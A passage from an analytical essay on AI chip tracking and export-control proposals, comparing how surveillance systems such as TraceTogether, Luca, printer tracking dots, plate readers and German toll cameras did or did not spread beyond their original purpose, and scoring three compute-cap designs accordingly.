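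The mildest options could lead to stricter ones if owners evade them. Rehman points out that if inspections are predictable, an owner can move incriminating equipment beforehand. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a smuggling case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and replace labels. If owners fooled audits this way, legislators would have a strong argument for requiring location signals from the chips.

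Rehman also wants the Commerce Department to keep a compulsory record of where exported chips are and who uses them, partly because it could help verify a future treaty. The June version leaves the record optional. A supporter can thus value an anti-smuggling measure for what it would make possible later.

### How Nvidia's optional tracking became compulsory

Nvidia's tracking software was still an optional update in December 2025, according to TRT World. Infobae reported that Nvidia confirmed Fleet Intelligence could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling. In early October 2026, Nvidia still described the known diversion of its chips as insignificant.

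Less than two months later, Nvidia announced that it would require some specialist cloud providers outside the United States to use the software. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the location data will support Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. Tracking therefore became compulsory for some customers before Congress had passed a law requiring it.

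The optional software made this easier because Nvidia had already built it and it already covered many chips, which is an example of the cost-lowering slope. But the software had been available for almost a year without becoming compulsory, and Nvidia changed its policy while Congress was preparing to act and investigating how the company's chips had reached China. The Standard noted that the new requirement could address some of lawmakers' concerns. Political pressure over smuggling was probably the main cause of the change, and the existing software determined what Nvidia could offer quickly.

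The change widened control over foreign cloud companies, but it did not give Nvidia a new way to switch off their chips. Nvidia could still refuse future sales to a customer that declined to be tracked. That threat may be enough to make a company that needs new chips every few years accept tracking.

### Whether tracking would lead to licences

The Chip Security Act would only help officials find a smuggled chip, whereas Representative Foster's planned licensing bill would let them stop it from working. Critics could cite Foster's bill as a very clear example of a next step.

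But Foster announced his plan before the Act had passed, and smuggling would be a reason to require licences even if Congress rejected the Act. Passing the Act could still change the chances that his plan succeeds.

Tracking will weaken Foster's case for licences if it deters smugglers, but strengthen it if it finds thousands of chips in China that nobody can stop. Suppose a licensing law has a 10% chance of passing within five years without the Act. With the Act, the chance is 8% if tracking works well and 25% if it mainly reveals chips that officials can't reach, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The average chance is then 16.5%, so the Act adds 6.5 percentage points. If licences would do 100 units of harm, someone who opposes them should support the Act only if it does more than 6.5 units of good.

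The pressure for operating licences would also depend on what else officials could do with the information. Under the June version, breaking the rules violates existing export law, so the government could punish an exporter without disabling the chip. It could also refuse export licences for further shipments to the same buyers. If those penalties stopped most smuggling, legislators who wanted tracking but disliked operating licences would have less reason to change their minds.

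## Why some control systems spread beyond their purpose and others did not

Britain's Cleanfeed filter and the American wiretap law both spread to new uses, which is largely why people still write about them. Journalists and campaigners have little to say about a system that does only its original job for 20 years, so a list of systems that spread can't show how often this happens.

### Counting the systems that stayed put

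A list of control systems that governments later put to new uses doesn't show how often control systems spread beyond their purpose. Suppose critics can name 20 that did. That would be 80% of the total if governments had built 25 control systems, but only 5% if they had built 400.

Several well-informed observers believe that control systems commonly spread beyond their purpose. The Register's *Euro Data watchdog warns of database creep* (2007) reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU watchdog, saw a trend of authorities extending access to databases once they existed. *The rise of the Surveillance Databases*, by the campaign group Privacy International, describes states opening databases to police and security agencies that had nothing to do with the original purpose. Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms* calls function creep the normal way algorithmic systems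 work, because engineers build them to be repurposed. These are judgements about a tendency, and none includes an estimate of how often systems spread.

No study seems to have counted how many of a full set of control systems spread beyond their purpose and how many didn't. Researchers would have to list each system when it began and check them all after the same number of years. Contact-tracing apps from the Covid-19 pandemic would be a good place to start, since *Data Management and Privacy Policy of COVID-19 Contact-Tracing Apps* identified 180 of them, covering 90 countries. Police are known to have sought data from at least two such apps, Singapore's TraceTogether and Germany's Luca. That is about 1% of the 180, but the true share could be much higher, because nobody has checked what happened to the data from all the others.

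Even a full count could mislead, because it would miss secret uses and depend on when the researchers looked. A Swedish law of 1973 let the security service tap the phones of suspected terrorists whom Sweden wanted to deport but couldn't, usually no more than three people a year. Official committees refused to extend it in 1988 and 1989, even after the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme. Someone counting in 2000 would have recorded the law as a control that hadn't spread, but in 2007 Sweden allowed similar surveillance of a much wider group.

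### New functions, altered capabilities and removed safeguards

The Swedish history comes from the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). In 2007, the government defended its new law by citing the old one as proof that such measures had a precedent. The government did not mention that the legislators of 1973 had accepted them only because they applied to so few people.

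Naarttijärvi distinguishes this kind of growth, in which a power reaches new people or purposes, from two others that attract less attention. One is a change in what the same power can do. In the 1960s, a record of someone's calls showed which numbers they had dialled from a landline, whereas a mobile phone's records can show where its owner was from minute to minute. Swedish legislators kept reusing, almost word for word, the old assessment that such records were much less sensitive than the calls themselves.

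Control systems can also spread when governments remove safeguards. In 2008, after a public backlash, the Swedish government promised to keep military monitoring of internet cables separate from police work. From 2013 the police could direct some of the monitoring, but they could not receive intelligence about matters under criminal investigation. Sweden removed that limit too in 2019, because the government thought it was impractical and stopped the system from working well, though police still could not use the intelligence within an investigation. The rule was so technical that few people outside the field would have noticed the change.

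All three could happen with AI chips. A government could use operating licences to collect fees, which would be a new function. Better software might let officials infer much more from the same records of a chip's work, which would increase the system's capability. Or the states that sign updates could reduce the number of signatures needed, which would remove a safeguard without changing the cap.

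### TraceTogether and the Apple–Google system

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 and promised to use its data only to contain the coronavirus, according to Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021). The app used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby and encrypted that record on the owner's phone, according to *TraceTogether Programme* by Balakrishnan (2020), the responsible minister. Residents could carry a small electronic token instead of using the app.

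In January 2021, Balakrishnan, the minister, told Parliament that police could get data from TraceTogether, Singapore's contact-tracing app. *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (Balakrishnan, 2021) explains that Singapore's criminal procedure law lets police order anyone to produce data for an investigation, and nobody had exempted TraceTogether. "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier," he said, referring to the Criminal Procedure Code. The new use required no new engineering, and it required no new law because this general police power was older than the app and already covered it.

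Parliament then narrowed the power. The new law let police use the data only to investigate seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping, according to *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) from MDDI, the digital development ministry. An official who misused the data could face two years in prison. Some members of Parliament wanted to add offences such as molestation, but the government refused (Tan, 2021, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*).

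The police had requested TraceTogether data only once, for a murder in May 2020. Tan said the request produced nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app. *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (Shanmugam, 2022) reports that the police had made no other requests by April 2022. The share of residents who had downloaded the app or collected a token rose from 78% in early January 2021 to more than 80% in February, although this does not show whether people kept using them.

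Singapore has since dismantled the system. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) says the government had deleted all the personal contact-tracing data by 1 February 2024, except data from the murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction. The programme had cost about S$180 million, mostly for the tokens, according to the health ministry's reply *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing* (2026). So in the best-known case of a contact-tracing app that spread beyond its purpose, the government tightened the rules and then abandoned an expensive system.

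Apple and Google designed their system so that a government would learn much less. Each phone broadcast a random number that changed every 10 to 20 minutes, and stored the numbers it received from other phones. If a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, the keys to that user's numbers went on a public list. Every other phone downloaded the list and checked for matches itself. In their *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), Google and Apple promised that only public health authorities could use the system, and that the companies would switch it off in each region when it was no longer needed.

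TraceTogether differed from the Apple–Google system more in what its records revealed than in where they were stored. People often cite its central database as the difference, but TraceTogether also kept records on people's own devices until they tested positive or the police asked for them. Singapore's health ministry held users' registration details and could work out whom a user had met. A phone with the Apple–Google system held only random numbers, which would identify nobody unless investigators also got keys from the other people's phones.

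Storing data on the device is a weak safeguard if someone can order the owner to hand the device over. It works much better when the stored record means little to anyone else. Even then, the protection depends on how well engineers implement the design. Google's *Exposure Notifications* mentions that, to improve privacy, Google later had to change how Android phones saved technical information in their system logs.

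The systems also differed in who controlled new uses. In April 2021, the National Health Service wanted its app for England and Wales to encourage infected users to upload a list of places they had visited. Apple and Google blocked the update because their rules forbade collecting location data, as Meyer (2021) reported in *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles*. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, welcomed the decision but said people should also worry that two companies could stop a government from making changes.

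The block had limited effect because a government could still collect the data another way. Meyer noted that Scotland had been sharing visit histories since December through a separate check-in app. An outside veto on one system doesn't prevent a government from building another, but the government does have to start again and ask people to install something new.

### A legal ban that failed

Some countries relied on law rather than design to restrict the use of contact-tracing data. Australia banned the use of its app's data for any other purpose, according to Fortune (2021). Germany also restricted the use of such data, but its experience with the Luca app shows that such a ban can fail.

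The Covid app Luca recorded when people entered and left restaurants and other venues. In November 2021, a man fell to his death after leaving a restaurant in Mainz, and police looking for witnesses persuaded the local health authority to release the Luca data, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022). 9to5Mac (2022) reported that they apparently did this by having an infection at the restaurant faked. The National's *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022) quotes a statement in which prosecutors admitted that there had been "no legal basis" for using the data. Prosecutors promised not to do so again, and a preliminary investigation found no other cases.

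The ban may still have prevented many requests, and it allowed critics to call this one illegal. But it could not stop a health office with access to the data from handing it over.

### Printer dots and banknote detection

Many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page. The dots are almost invisible on white paper and typically encode the printer's serial number and often the date and time. Manufacturers began adding them in the 1980s to reassure governments that colour copiers would not help counterfeiters, and generally didn't tell customers. After outside researchers decoded one manufacturer's pattern in 2005, the US Secret Service said the dots were strictly a measure against counterfeiting.

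In 2017, the news site The Intercept published a scan of a secret report from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The scan included the tracking dots, and outsiders soon used them to work out when the report was printed and on which printer. By then the FBI had arrested Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, who later pleaded guilty to leaking the report.

It is unclear whether investigators used the dots to identify Winner, so this case is weaker evidence than people often assume. According to the FBI's affidavit, which didn't mention the dots, an internal check found that six people had printed the report and that only Winner had exchanged emails with the news site from her work computer. The case does show that the dots could identify the source of a leak, a use unrelated to counterfeiting.

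The tracking dots had not changed, but outsiders had learned to read them and newspapers now put high-quality scans of leaked documents online. In Naarttijärvi's terms, this is an altered capability. Manufacturers still add tracking marks to colour laser prints, although researchers in Dresden released free software in 2018 that can hide some of the patterns under extra dots.

Banknote detection also began as a measure against counterfeiting. Many colour copiers will not copy a page if they detect a pattern of five small rings that central banks print on their notes. Since about 2003, image-editing programs such as Adobe Photoshop have blocked users from opening pictures of many banknotes. These programs detect a different hidden mark, using software that a group of central banks supplied.

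Some users were angry that Adobe had added the detector without telling them. But more than 20 years later, it still does roughly the same job, and no government is known to have used it to stop people from copying political documents.

The most likely explanation is that the detector leaves nothing for anyone else to use. It blocks the job when it finds a banknote and otherwise does nothing. The printer dots put identifying information on every page, though almost all pages have nothing to do with money. Anyone who later obtains a page can use that information for their own purposes without asking the manufacturer.

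The detector could still be put to new uses. Someone could print the rings on a confidential report, and some copiers would then refuse to copy it. A software company could also replace the detector with one that looked for other images. In 2021, Apple proposed checking photographs being uploaded to its cloud storage against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. Critics objected that governments could demand additions to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. An updatable compute cap is much more like a detector with a replaceable list than like a copier that recognises five rings.

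### American plate readers and German toll cameras

Number-plate readers photograph each passing vehicle and record its plate, the time and the place. American police departments bought them mainly to find stolen cars and people suspected of serious crimes. The digital rights group EFF complains that police end up using technology promoted for such purposes to enforce traffic rules and track protesters.

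Immigration officials also wanted the data. Civil liberties lawyers obtained documents showing that, by 2019, more than 9,000 officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could search a commercial plate database. In May 2025, the news site 404 Media published records from another network, run by Flock Safety. Local and state police had made more than 4,000 searches that seemed to be for immigration enforcement, some as favours to federal officers. ICE had no contract with Flock for direct access.

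Some states, including Illinois, had already barred police from sharing plate data for immigration enforcement. But in August 2025, an Illinois state audit found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to the state's data. Flock then paused its trial programmes with federal agencies. By early 2026, several cities had ended their contracts with the company.

Flock's network made the new use easy. A single town's cameras could show only who drove through that town, but Flock let thousands of departments search one another's records, which expanded what police could do with existing cameras. A new use also didn't need approval from anyone in charge of the whole system, because an officer in one department could type a plate number and a brief reason and get results from across the country.

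Germany has photographed lorries since 2005 to check that they have paid the motorway toll. The toll system could help police find suspects, but the law allows officials to use the data only for the toll and expressly forbids seizing it under other laws. If a vehicle does not owe a toll, the operator must delete its picture immediately.

Police and politicians have tried to lift the ban on using German toll data to investigate crimes. In 2005, after a lorry driver killed a car park attendant, Wolfgang Schäuble, then interior minister, wanted to allow access for serious crimes. A few years later, a lorry driver began shooting at other vehicles on German motorways. Federal police could not use the toll data, so they put their own plate readers along parts of the motorway and caught him in 2013. Their chief then asked for access to the toll data in such cases, but the ban stayed in place.

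The toll system did grow in another way. At first it covered lorries of at least 12 tonnes on motorways, but by July 2024 it covered most goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes on all federal main roads. The ban on other uses did not prevent this, since charging more lorries is still charging a toll. A similar ban would not prevent a compute cap from being lowered, since a lower cap is still a compute cap.

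The German law is clearer than most American ones, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Illinois law and the rules covering Luca also contained clear bans. The systems also differed in how many people could release the data, and a ban seems to work better when few people can break it. One company operates the German toll system for the federal government, so a court or minister can easily tell who is responsible for obeying the ban. Thousands of American police departments could search the plate network, and many local health offices could request Luca data.

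Danish license plate readers have served several purposes since 2016, including enforcing parking and environmental rules, according to a study described in Independent Institute's *Something is Rotten in the State of Denmark*. The contrast is therefore not simply between Europe and America.

### Scoring three chip designs

Three features distinguish most of the systems that spread from those that did not. The systems that spread stored identifying records that other people could obtain, their equipment could serve other purposes without much new engineering, and a single official or agency could start a new use. For each feature, the table gives a chip design 2 points if it resembles the systems that spread, 0 if it resembles those that did not, and 1 if it falls between them.

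| Feature | Fixed cap | Updatable cap | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records that others can obtain | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Equipment that can serve other purposes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| How easily someone can authorise a new use | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The fixed cap stores its limit and all its other rules in permanent memory. It resembles the copier that recognises five rings, because nobody can change its purpose without replacing the chip. It still scores 1 for records, since the devices have to record how much computation went into a model. Those records can stay with the chip's owner, but TraceTogether showed that police may be able to order an owner to produce them.

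The updatable cap keeps the same records, but it runs on general-purpose hardware that can enforce almost any rule. It scores 1 for authorisation because several states must sign each update. If one government could sign alone, the total would rise to 5.

For an operating licence, the issuer keeps a central list of chips and their owners and updates it with each renewal. Nothing in the chip checks why a renewal was refused, so the issuer can use refusals for any purpose. A single issuer can also start using them for a new purpose without asking anyone. If any of several states could renew the licence, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, the total would fall to 5, the same as for an updatable cap controlled by one government. The number of parties who must agree can therefore matter as much as the type of mechanism.

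The table omits legal limits because they depend on the law rather than the chip. A ban like the one on German toll data would help with any of the three designs. It would probably help most with the operating licence, where little else prevents new uses, but only if a court could enforce it against the issuer.

The scores also apply to a system only as it is on its first day. If the signers of an updatable cap weakened their own signature requirement, the cap's authorisation score would rise from 1 to 2. A baseline ruleset that nobody could override would lower the score for serving other purposes. The fixed cap's low total does not account for the drawbacks of permanent rules.

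Adding up the points treats the three features as equally important, which is a guess. The pairs don't show which feature matters most, because the two systems in each pair differ in several ways. TraceTogether and the Apple–Google system differed in what they recorded and who controlled them, and the American and German cameras also operate in countries with very different courts and police forces.

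Three pairs are also easy to explain after the fact. Suppose that stored data, general-purpose equipment, legal limits and control over new uses had no effect on whether systems spread. Each would still have a 50% chance of matching the outcome of a given pair by luck. The chance that at least one would match is 1 − (½)⁴, or about 94%, so the chance of finding a false explanation for all three pairs is about 82%.

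The pairs were also easy to find because they are well known, so they have the same selection problem as the critics' lists. A better test would be to score all 180 contact-tracing apps on these features before finding out what happened to their data.
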